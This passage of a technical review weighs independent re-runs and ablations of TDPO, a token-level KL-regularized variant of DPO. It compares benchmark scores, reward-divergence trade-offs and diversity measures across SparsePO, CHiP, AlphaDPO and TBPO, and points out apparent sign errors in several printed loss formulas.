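| GPT-2 Large | IMDb movie reviews | 17 values, 0.01 to 20 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Anthropic HH dialogues | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | Python programs that pass or fail tests | tuned, 0.1 to 10 | not given |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (two sets of labels) | UltraFeedback prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts | 0.1 | 0.01 |
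| Gemma-2-2B-it | UltraFeedback prompts | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first four rows are from Christopoulou and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhu and colleagues. UltraFeedback is a large public collection of prompts and scored responses. For the three instruction-tuned models, Zhu and colleagues generated five responses per prompt with each model, ranked them with a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM), and used the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked as the chosen and rejected responses.

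Nguyen and colleagues also used UltraFeedback. They trained Mistral 7B on a version with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, and Llama 3 8B on a version labeled with ArmoRM. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

### Reward and divergence on movie reviews

Zeng and colleagues had also tested TDPO on IMDb movie reviews with GPT-2 Large, so this re-run comes closest to repeating one of their experiments. Christopoulou and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on movie reviews and sampled two continuations of each review's first five to eight tokens. The continuation that a sentiment classifier scored as more positive became the chosen response. Every 100 training steps, they generated one review per test prompt and recorded its classifier score and its divergence from the reference model. Plotting these points for all 17 values of β gives a reward–KL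 frontier for each method.

In an independent re-run, TDPO1 reached high rewards at larger divergences. At moderate divergences, it matched one of the testing group's own methods, which beat DPO, so TDPO1 also beat DPO in that range. Zeng and colleagues likewise reported that TDPO struck a better balance between reward and divergence than DPO on this task.

In this run, TDPO2 diverged slightly more than TDPO1 without achieving higher reward, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported that TDPO2 controlled divergence better. Since TDPO2 is the version they recommend, this is the most direct conflict between the re-runs and the original results. The size of the conflict is hard to judge because the comparison consists of a plot and a verbal description, and does not give numbers for the gaps.

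TDPO2 diverged further than TDPO1 in Christopoulou and colleagues' re-run, and the value of α may have contributed. They used 0.7, which they describe as the best value Zeng and colleagues reported for IMDb, although the original default was 0.5. But a higher α should restrain the policy more, so it doesn't obviously explain the larger divergence.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

The next table gives the main results from two of the papers. The Open LLM Leaderboard is Hugging Face's suite of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests, and its second version is much harder than its first. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

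| Re-run | Model | Measure | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopoulou and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Leaderboard 2 average | 5.74 | 5.71 (TDPO1), 5.32 (TDPO2) |
| Christopoulou and colleagues | StarCoder-1B | HumanEval pass@1 | 14.61 | 14.46 (TDPO1), 13.30 (TDPO2) |
| Christopoulou and colleagues | StarCoder-1B | MBPP pass@1 | 21.36 | 21.58 (TDPO1), 19.93 (TDPO2) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Leaderboard 1 average | 59.30 | 58.41 |
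| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Leaderboard 1 average | 66.24 | 67.91 |

The Pythia averages are weak evidence about alignment. The model was trained on dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the leaderboard measures neither. The leaderboard also rescales its multiple-choice scores so that random guessing gets zero, and a model this small scores close to zero on most of the tests. DPO and both versions of TDPO scored exactly zero on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

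TDPO2's lower average comes entirely from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple instructions such as a word limit. On the other five tests, TDPO2 averaged 2.09 and DPO 1.64. Christopoulou and colleagues count IFEval twice in the average, once by instruction and once by prompt. On the instruction measure, the model scored 25.90 before preference training, 21.46 after DPO and 18.47 after TDPO2. The model lost more of its ability to follow instructions with TDPO2 than with DPO, whereas a method that kept the policy closer to the reference model might have preserved more of it.

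On programming, however, TDPO1 improved StarCoder-1B about as much as DPO did, while TDPO2 produced only about half of DPO's gain. The model started at 12.22 percent on HumanEval and 17.83 percent on MBPP. The smaller gain is consistent with TDPO2's pull towards the reference model on shared prefixes, because two programs that solve the same problem often begin with the same lines. But the experiment doesn't isolate that pull, and the training set had only 183 problems.

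Christopoulou and colleagues also chose β for each method by its pass@10 score on HumanEval, one of the two test sets, so the HumanEval scores are somewhat optimistic for every method. But they tuned β the same way for TDPO and DPO, and TDPO2 still scored lower than DPO at pass@1 on both test sets.

The two averages from Nguyen and colleagues point in opposite directions. Their individual scores show where the difference comes from:

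| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TDPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 82.39 | 82.70 | 81.23 | 83.29 |
| ARC (school science) | 59.40 | 61.54 | 56.05 | 59.04 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 59.15 | 57.17 | 61.70 | 61.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.30 | 43.48 | 48.47 | 51.76 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 77.74 | 76.95 | 75.84 | 76.55 |
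| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.87 | 28.65 | 74.20 | 75.10 |

On Mistral, TDPO has a lower average than DPO only because it scores 6.22 points lower on GSM8K. Without that test, TDPO would average 64.37 and DPO 64.20. On Llama, TDPO beats DPO on all six tests. TDPO beats DPO with both models on HellaSwag, ARC and TruthfulQA, its most consistent advantage in any of the benchmark re-runs.

Nguyen and colleagues publish a standard error for each score. If the errors are independent, TDPO's lead on Llama is about 2.5 standard errors and its deficit on Mistral about 1.4. These errors reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed, which could be large enough to change the ranking.

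### Scores from language-model judges

Zhu and colleagues tested open-ended answers instead. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench each use a language model to compare a policy's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Each cell below gives DPO's win rate first and TDPO's second, in percent:

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 / 40.7 | 30.4 / 30.2 | 37.5 / 39.0 |
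| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.3 | 36.2 / 36.7 | 46.3 / 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 23.1 | 29.4 / 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.5 | 26.4 / 27.0 | 43.1 / 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 9.9 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 11.7 | 19.5 / 15.7 |

They describe TDPO's performance in the first four settings as "very close" to DPO's, and the results support this. Across all five settings, TDPO scores an average of 0.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 higher on Arena-Hard, but 1.7 lower on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40 percent has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, which is larger than any difference between the two methods on that benchmark. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so even its largest gap, 3.8 points, is equivalent to three questions.

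MT-Bench also scores each model from 1 to 10. TDPO's score equals DPO's in two settings and is 0.1 to 0.3 lower in the other three. Nguyen and colleagues got a more favorable result for TDPO on the same questions. They had two language models compare each baseline's answers with their own method's, and TDPO was the strongest baseline, with many ties. That suggests it did better than DPO, although they didn't compare the two directly.

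### Diversity

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that TDPO preserves diversity. On 100 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, they measured predictive entropy, self-BLEU and Distinct-1. They grouped TDPO with DPO, as having moderate Distinct-1, lower entropy and higher self-BLEU. The model with only supervised fine-tuning had high entropy and low self-BLEU, so TDPO did not prevent the loss of diversity on those two measures.

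Zeng and colleagues had found higher entropy with TDPO than with DPO on the HH dialogues. Both findings can be right, since the models and data differ, but the newer one shows that adding the KL term doesn't reliably raise entropy. Nguyen and colleagues present their measurements as a plot and describe groups of methods in words, so TDPO could still have a small advantage within its group.

The summarization experiment by Christopoulou and colleagues is closer to a proper test of the trade-off because it varies the sampling temperature. They trained GPT-J-6B on summaries of Reddit posts, then sampled five summaries for each of 120 posts at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They measured relevance by similarity to a reference summary, using ROUGE-L for shared word sequences and BERTScore for similar meaning. They also measured self-BLEU and EDNA, which combines diversity with faithfulness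 to the post.

The paper's own method had the better trade-off between relevance and self-BLEU, but did worse on EDNA. The paper groups DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 together as baselines and reports no advantage for either TDPO version. The gaps between all the methods shrank as the temperature rose, and at 1.0 the methods were comparable. If TDPO's KL term had a separate benefit, TDPO should have had higher relevance than DPO at the same self-BLEU. The test used only one value of β, and similarity to a reference summary is a rough measure of quality, since a good summary can use different words.

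The programming experiment adds a measure of useful variety. If TDPO found a wider range of correct solutions than DPO, its relative performance should improve as the number of attempts rises. Christopoulou and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.6:

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 12.22 | 14.61 | 14.46 | 13.30 |
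| HumanEval, pass@10 | 24.69 | 28.42 | 27.42 | 26.06 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 38.41 | 46.34 | 46.34 | 45.73 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 17.83 | 21.36 | 21.58 | 19.93 |
| MBPP, pass@10 | 39.94 | 44.71 | 44.48 | 42.51 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | 59.60 | 62.40 | 61.60 | 62.00 |

TDPO2 trails DPO by more with ten attempts per problem than with one, but the gap nearly disappears with 100. With 100 attempts on HumanEval, DPO solves 76 of the 164 problems and TDPO2 solves 75. TDPO2 can therefore solve almost as many problems as DPO, but it solves them less often. It never overtakes DPO, so these results don't suggest that extra variety makes up for its lower accuracy.

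### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain when TDPO beats DPO. TDPO1 beat DPO on GPT-2 Large, the smallest model, and TDPO beat DPO on Llama 3 8B but not on the similarly sized Mistral 7B. The two larger models were also trained on different preference data, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the model alone.

The weight on the KL term is a more promising explanation, especially for Zhu and colleagues. They reused DPO's settings for TDPO and added a "KL-penalty scale of 0.01". If that scale is α, it is one-fiftieth of the original default. With β also at 0.01, a rejected response whose sequential KL exceeded the chosen one's by 100 would change the value inside the sigmoid by only 0.01.

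The effect on the gradient would be equally small. In the earlier worked example, setting α = 0.01 changes the logit updates only from DPO's 0.80, −0.95 and 0.15 to 0.797, −0.948 and 0.151. TDPO would then be nearly the same method as DPO, so the two should score similarly whether or not the KL term is useful at its normal strength.

The 0.01 may instead multiply the KL difference directly, replacing the product αβ. The two Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs, which used β = 0.01, would then be equivalent to α = 1, and the other three runs to α = 0.1. That would make the Llama runs fair tests of a strong KL term, and their scores are still close to DPO's.

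Zhu and colleagues also searched for good values of β and the learning rate for DPO, then used the same values for TDPO. Authors who use TDPO as a baseline have a reason to tune their own method more carefully. That bias affects DPO too, so it matters less when comparing the two baselines, but tuning only DPO could still favor it over TDPO.

Tuning can matter more than the choice between DPO and TDPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and PairRM labels, Zhu and colleagues got an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 34.8 percent from DPO at β = 0.1 and 41.7 percent at β = 0.01. This 6.9-point difference is more than six times the largest gap between TDPO and DPO on the same benchmark.

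Training length had an even larger effect. When Zhu and colleagues continued DPO until its loss stopped falling, the win rate dropped from 41.7 to 30.7 percent, almost exactly where the model had started. On Arena-Hard it fell to 17.9 percent, below the initial 21.4. A term that limits drift should help most in long runs, when the policy has more opportunity to drift, but they did not train TDPO to the same point, so their comparison covers only short training.

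Zhu and colleagues and Christopoulou and colleagues both used AdamW instead of the original RMSprop. Christopoulou and colleagues also used a fifth of the original learning rate for the HH dialogues, and Zhu and colleagues used between a tenth and a seventh of it. A lower rate can leave the policy closer to the reference model, where the KL term has little gradient.

Even DPO's results vary between papers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, report an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 50.8 percent for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels. Zhu and colleagues report 40.8 percent for the same model and reward model. Differences in hyperparameters, sampling or the judge could explain the gap. Comparing TDPO's score from one paper with DPO's from another is therefore unreliable.

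Wu and colleagues also compare TDPO with AlphaDPO, and cite the result as evidence for computing the margin from whole responses. But AlphaDPO also averages log-probabilities over response length and adds a target margin, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of TDPO's KL term. Comparing TDPO with DPO while holding everything else fixed would be more informative.

It is also unclear whether Christopoulou and colleagues implemented TDPO correctly. They state that their own loss reduces to TDPO when every token has a weight of one, but their printed formula uses the reverse KL and subtracts the rejected response's KL from the chosen one's, which is the opposite of TDPO. A loss with that sign would fall as the policy moved further from the reference model on rejected responses. The error may be confined to the derivation of their new method, and they cite the original paper for their TDPO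 baselines. They also list a value of α for TDPO1, whose original formula has no such coefficient. Anyone repeating their runs should check the TDPO code before drawing conclusions from TDPO2's lower scores.

### Divergence on chosen and rejected responses

None of these papers' main results include TDPO's sequential KL on chosen and rejected responses throughout training, so they can't show whether TDPO balances the two.

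Christopoulou and colleagues plot the token-level KL separately for chosen and rejected responses, but only for their own method. For TDPO2, they show heat maps of the KL at each token of an example review. They interpret these as evidence that TDPO2 keeps most tokens close to the reference model, more strictly than their own method does. The maps can't show whether TDPO2 reduced the KL relative to DPO, because there is no map for DPO and the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

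Wu and colleagues also plot both KLs over training, as the TDPO paper does, but only for AlphaDPO and SimPO. These re-runs therefore do not independently test the central claim that TDPO's KL term narrows the gap between the two divergences. A group that has already trained both policies could measure the KLs with a single extra pass over held-out pairs.

### Use in released models

These four papers use TDPO for comparison, not to train a model they recommend. They show that researchers can train models of up to 8 billion parameters with it, but not that any developer has chosen it for a released model. Hugging Face's DPO trainer doesn't include TDPO, so a developer would have to add and test the loss, and the small, inconsistent gains in these re-runs give little reason to do so.

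## Modified versions and what their ablations show

Researchers have since weighted TDPO's KL term token by token, moved it outside the sigmoid, replaced it with a log-ratio and split it across positions. Most of these versions beat DPO in their designers' own tests, but each also changes something besides the KL term. An ablation, which repeats a test with one part of the method removed or replaced, can show which part is responsible for a gain. Two of the papers report ablations that remove the KL term, and a third reports one that replaces it with another quantity.

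### Token masks in SparsePO and MaPO

Christopoulou and colleagues start from the idea that a few tokens decide most preferences, such as "good" or "weak" in a movie review. They multiply the KL penalty in TDPO's one-step objective by a mask m(s), a number that depends on the prefix s:

E[ Adv_ref(s, a) ] − β m(s) KL( π_θ(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ).

The mask makes β vary by position. Where m is 0.1, the policy pays a tenth of the usual price for leaving the reference model. Repeating TDPO's derivation with the mask gives

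Adv_ref(s, a) = β m(s) log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β m(s) KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ).

The resulting loss is TDPO1 with the log-ratio and the KL at each position multiplied by the same mask. A small mask value lets the target policy move further at that position, but it also shrinks the position's share of the loss, and so its gradient. A position with a mask of zero does not contribute to training.

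The paper offers two kinds of mask. MaPO computes its mask from the reference model's internal activations, so the mask needs no training. For each token, it averages the activations within each feed-forward, attention and residual output, standardizes these averages over the response, and then averages them across the outputs. SparsePO learns its mask with a small network that takes the reference model's hidden states at every layer as input. The network uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so many mask values are exactly zero. MaPO applies one mask to both the log-ratios and the KL terms. SparsePO can do the same or learn a separate mask for each.

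Neither kind of mask quite fits the derivation, which requires a mask between 0 and 1 that depends only on the prefix. MaPO's standardized values average zero over a response, so some must be negative unless the code rescales them. Standardizing over the whole response also lets later tokens affect earlier masks. SparsePO's masks have no upper limit, and the formula for π* divides by zero when a mask is zero. Using separate masks for the log-ratio and the KL also departs from the derivation, which weights both by the same β m(s).

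Learning a separate KL mask also lets training lower the loss without changing the policy. If the KL on rejected responses raises the loss, training can remove that penalty by shrinking the mask on tokens typical of those responses.

### The reversed KL in the SparsePO paper

The reverse KL and the swapped responses in the printed SparsePO loss come from the derivation in the appendix. The derivation arrives at −E[ log(π*/π_ref) ], averaged under the reference model. This equals the forward KL with a plus sign, but Christopoulou and colleagues write it as the reverse KL with a minus sign.

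The correction changes the objective, not just the notation. An advantage must average zero under the reference model. The corrected expression does, but the printed one averages −β m(s) times the sum of the forward and reverse KLs.

In the earlier worked example, with every mask set to one, the printed loss is 0.577, compared with 0.587 for DPO and 0.602 for TDPO1. The printed KL term therefore lowers the loss relative to DPO, while TDPO1's KL term raises it.

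The training code may have the correct sign even though the printed formula does not. If the code follows the printed formula, the results for SparsePO and MaPO are not evidence about TDPO's KL term.

### What the masks learned, and what they improved

On movie reviews, about 80 percent of the values in SparsePO's separate log-ratio mask were zero at the start of training. That share rose slightly, then fell to as little as 20 percent by the end. The KL mask became sparser as β increased. At low β, its share of zeros could stay below 20 percent, so the KL term dominated the loss. At high β, both masks were so sparse that they significantly hindered learning.

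Runs with a sparse KL mask had lower KL, which Christopoulou and colleagues interpret as the mask limiting the number of tokens that can diverge. But a zero in the mask removes the KL penalty on that token, which leaves it freer to diverge. A larger β, combined with a log-ratio mask that blocks most of the training signal, would lower the KL even without the KL mask.

The SparsePO paper also presents it as an advantage that the method can move much further from the reference model with little or no loss of reward. On a reward–KL frontier, however, the same reward at a larger divergence is a worse result. The extra divergence would be useful only if it made the reviews more varied, and this experiment didn't measure variety.

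The benchmark results for both methods are mixed. After training on the Anthropic HH dialogues, SparsePO with a shared mask averaged 6.65 on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, MaPO 6.45, SparsePO with separate masks 6.25 and DPO 5.74. The model scored 7.22 before any preference training, so every method lowered its score. SparsePO also trained at half the learning rate of the other methods, which could account for part of its lead over DPO, since a lower rate tends to leave a policy closer to its starting point. The learning rate is less likely to explain MaPO's lead, because the paper lists the lower rate only for SparsePO.

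In the programming tests, with 100 attempts per problem, the model trained with the shared mask solved 12 more of the 500 MBPP problems than the DPO model, but 6 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. In the summarization test, SparsePO had the better trade-off between relevance and self-BLEU, but it used β = 0.1 while DPO and TDPO used 0.5, so either the masks or the lower β may explain the difference.

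The paper's ablations use Pythia-410M and 7,000 preference pairs. A learned shared mask averaged 8.14 on the leaderboard, and a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 averaged 7.51. A learned mask restricted to zeros and ones did worse than the random one, at 7.01.

The learned mask's advantage over the random one comes entirely from IFEval, the test of simple instructions. On the other five tests, the random mask averages 4.54 and the learned one 4.28. Changing the weight decay on the learned mask moved its average across all six tests between 7.46 and 8.14 with no clear pattern, a range slightly larger than the gap between the learned and random masks. So it isn't clear that the choice of tokens matters.

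These ablations don't test whether masking improves on TDPO at the same settings, because none of them sets both masks to one. They also don't test whether the masked KL contributes anything, which would require setting the KL mask to zero while keeping the log-ratio mask.

In experiments with DPO and TDPO, Christopoulou and colleagues find that keeping a model close to the reference model doesn't guarantee higher reward or better performance on other tasks. They think uniform KL control can even get in the way when the preference is complex, as with helpfulness or working code.

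### CHiP and hallucination in image models

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, tried to reduce such hallucinations by adding four losses together:

L_CHiP = L_visual + L_response + λ L_segment + γ L_token.

The response loss is ordinary DPO with an image in the prompt. The segment loss is a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the passages where the two responses differ. The visual loss compares two images instead of two responses, so that the model learns to find the chosen response more likely with the original image than with a noisy copy. The token loss is where TDPO comes in:

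L_token = sg( β D(y_w) ) − β D(y_l).

This is TDPO2's KL difference with its sign reversed. Adding it to u inside the sigmoid would correctly give TDPO2. CHiP's formula puts it outside the sigmoid, as a separate loss to minimize, where the same sign has the opposite effect. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the first term, so training can lower this loss only by raising D(y_l). Taken literally, the formula trains the policy to move away from the reference model on rejected responses.

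Nothing limits that push, because forward KL has no upper bound and the term is outside the sigmoid, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the pair becomes easier. With γ = 0.1, the token loss has more weight than the response loss once σ(−u) drops below 0.1. The code may differ from the formula.

Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 pairs from a dataset called RLHF-V. In each pair, the chosen response is a corrected version of the rejected one. They tested the result on Object HalBench, which counts objects that a description mentions but the image doesn't contain, and on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to questions about images. All the figures here are hallucination rates in percent:

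| Losses used in training | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only (DPO) | 11.03 | 6.61 | 43.75 |
| Response and visual | 9.76 | 5.47 | 41.71 |
| Response, visual and token | 8.55 | 5.16 | 40.63 |
| Response, visual and segment | 6.08 | 3.77 | 40.75 |
| All four (CHiP) | 4.92 | 3.21 | 39.63 |

Adding the token loss lowers the response-level rate on Object HalBench by about 1.2 points, both with and without the segment loss. The other two columns also improve in both comparisons. This consistency is the best evidence in these papers that a sequential KL term helps.

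The 1.2-point effect is small, though. Object HalBench has 300 test cases, so the difference is three or four responses, and a rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The segment loss lowers the rate by about 3.7 points, and removing the visual loss from the full method raises it from 4.92 to 9.19 percent.

Part of CHiP's overall improvement may also come from describing less of each image. On AMBER, another image benchmark, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 38.9 percent with DPO to 24.5 percent with CHiP. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects actually in the images, down from 61.0 to 57.8 percent.

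The effect of the token loss is also uncertain because it depends on which sign the code uses. With TDPO2's sign, the loss would have kept the policy closer to the reference model on rejected responses. In pairs made by correction, the two responses often begin with the same words, and the loss would also have acted as a plain KL penalty on that shared opening. With the printed sign, it would have pushed the policy away from the reference model on both the rejected responses and the shared openings. The ablation supports including the term, but it supports TDPO's reason for including it only if the code uses TDPO's sign.

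### AlphaDPO and its claimed link to TDPO

AlphaDPO builds on SimPO, which drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over response length and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed target γ. Wu and colleagues let the target vary from pair to pair:

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − sg( γ + αM* ) ) ].

Here |y| is the length of a response, and γ and α are unrelated to the γ in CHiP and the α in TDPO2. M is the same quantity as DPO's log-ratio margin u, and M* is its standardized version. A pair on which the policy already has a large margin therefore gets a higher target.

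To connect this with TDPO, they present a lemma that TDPO's KL difference approximately equals M. The lemma assumes that the sequential KL of a response is close to log( π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) ), the response's log-ratio with its sign reversed. This in effect replaces the average over the vocabulary at each position with the value for the one token that occurs there.

This is the same one-token estimate that would prevent TDPO1 from learning. In the earlier worked example, it gives a δ of 0.225 instead of 0.034.

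The proof in the appendix has two further problems. It starts from the log-ratio with the opposite sign, reaches δ ≈ −M, and rewrites −M as M. It also justifies the approximation by replacing the average under the reference model with a uniform average, on the grounds that the reference model may be unreliable. But a uniform average isn't the value for the response's own token either. At the second position of the rejected response in the worked example, the uniform average is 0.537 and the token's value is 1.792.

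δ and M would affect training differently even if they had the same value. AlphaDPO applies a stop-gradient to M, so M changes how much weight each pair gets but contributes no gradient of its own. In TDPO2, the gradient of the rejected response's KL pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

The stop-gradient matters a great deal to AlphaDPO. Without it, the loss can fall by reducing the very margin that training is supposed to increase. In the ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, removing it cut the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 58.7 to 2.7 percent. (Length control adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.)

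Wu and colleagues also ran AlphaDPO with TDPO's KL difference δ as the target in place of the log-ratio margin M, which is a more useful comparison than the lemma. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 56.9 percent with δ and 58.7 percent with M. The score with M matches AlphaDPO's score in the ArmoRM setting, where SimPO had 55.6 percent, so δ added 1.3 points to SimPO and M added 3.1. These win rates have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gain from δ and M's lead over δ could both be noise.

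Unmodified TDPO scored 52.8. AlphaDPO scored 5.9 points higher, and SimPO alone accounts for 2.8 of those points. Averaging over length is especially important. Without it, AlphaDPO's score fell to 51.1, below TDPO's and level with DPO's in the same test.

Another of their ablations raises doubts about whether the content of the target matters much. They replaced the policy-to-reference ratio in the target with the reference model's probability alone, and then with its inverse. These changes adjust the target in opposite directions, but both scored 56.3.

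Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score with δ to errors in token-level calculations when the reference model is poor. That is possible, but the choice of α could also explain the lower score. δ and M differ in scale and in how they vary between pairs, so a value of α that suits M may not suit δ.

### TBPO: one comparison per position

Nguyen and colleagues keep TDPO's advantage formula but compare the two responses one position at a time. In their TBPO-A variant, the value for position t is

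v_t = β( ℓ_w,t − ℓ_l,t ) − β( K_l,t − K_w,t ),

where ℓ is the log-ratio of the token at that position and K is the forward KL there, for the chosen response (w) or the rejected one (l). The K terms are necessary because the two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so anything that depends only on the prefix no longer cancels. The loss is an average over positions up to the length of the shorter response. Any tokens beyond that point in the longer response are ignored.

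The loss function also differs from DPO's. At the paper's settings, it reduces to (e^(−v) − v − 1)/4 for each position. At v = 0 its slope has the same magnitude as DPO's, 0.5. As v grows, the magnitude of DPO's slope approaches zero, while this loss's approaches 0.25, so easy positions keep affecting the policy.

TBPO-A estimates each KL with K3, using tokens drawn from the reference model, as a forward KL requires. At the second position of the rejected response in the worked example, K3 gives 0.130, 0.958 or 0.038, depending on which token is drawn. The probability-weighted average of these values is 0.360, which equals the exact KL.

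The sampled KL estimate saved no time overall. On the same four GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29 minutes and TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes. Computing the KL exactly would remove the sampling noise.

TBPO-Q, the other variant, has no KL term. It compares values of Q_ref instead of advantages, which leaves the normalizer Z(s) of each prefix uncancelled. A small network attached to the language model predicts log Z(s), and a stop-gradient keeps this network's training from changing the language model.

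The paper's main ablation removes the correction for different prefixes, which is the KL difference in TBPO-A and the difference in log Z in TBPO-Q. These are averages over the six tests of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| DPO | 66.24 |
| TBPO without the correction | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 |

The KL correction adds 2.13 points, and the score rises on all six tests. The gain is roughly three standard errors, judging by those published for TBPO-A, although a different random seed could also move the averages. Without any KL, the other changes, including the comparison by position and the new loss function, add another 2.13 points over DPO.

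TBPO-Q has no KL term but improves almost as much as TBPO-A, whose result would otherwise be good evidence for the term. The correction in TBPO-Q sends no gradient into the language model, so it can only change how much each position counts. Limiting divergence therefore can't explain TBPO-Q's gain and may not explain TBPO-A's.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the two variants approximating the same correction, but the corrections aren't the same in general, because log Z and the KL differ by V_ref/β. In the earlier two-token example, with the reward of AX raised to 4 and β = 1, log Z differs by 2.325 between the prefixes A and B, while the KL differs by 1.325. If two different corrections work equally well, adjusting for the prefix in some way may matter more than using the specific correction derived in TDPO.

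For diversity, they report that both variants had the best combination of predictive entropy, self-BLEU and Distinct-1 among the methods they compared. They ran the version without the correction only on the leaderboard tests, so the diversity results can't be attributed to the KL term.

### Varying the constraint without a KL term

Se-DPO (2026) varies the strength of the KL constraint by position, as SparsePO's masks do, but does not compute a KL over the full vocabulary.

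Leaving out the KL need not be a shortcut. In TDPO's one-step problem, a strength that varies by prefix still requires a KL term, as the corrected SparsePO formula shows. In the multi-step problem that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used to derive DPO, it doesn't. If the penalty at prefix s has strength β(s), the optimal policy satisfies

β(s) log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = R(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

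The values still cancel when summed over a response, for any β(s) that depends only on the prefix. Suppose the penalty in the original two-token example has strength 1 at the start and after B, but 0.5 after A. The weighted log-ratios then add up to 0.615 for AX and −0.385 for BX, a difference of 1, which matches the difference in rewards.

A developer needs only the log-ratios that DPO already computes to control the policy more tightly at some positions than at others. An improvement from such a method is evidence for weighting tokens unequally, but not for or against TDPO's KL difference.

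### Separating the KL term from the weighting

A KL term inside the sigmoid affects training through its value, which changes how much weight a pair or position gets, and through its gradient, which changes the direction in which the policy moves. TDPO's argument for balancing divergence depends on the gradient. But if the AlphaDPO experiment with δ kept the paper's stop-gradient, it tests only the value. TBPO-Q shows that a correction can help through its value alone.

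A simple experiment could separate the effect of the weighting from that of the pull toward the reference model. It would train TDPO2 once as usual and once with a stop-gradient on both KL terms, which keeps the weighting but removes the pull. If both runs scored the same, the weighting would explain the gains. None of these papers includes this comparison.

The training data also limits how far CHiP's result generalizes. Corrected descriptions share long stretches of text with the originals, and TDPO2's KL penalty acts most directly on those shared stretches. Two independent answers to an UltraFeedback prompt, however, may diverge after a few words. The same term could therefore reduce hallucinations in image descriptions but do very little for a general chatbot.
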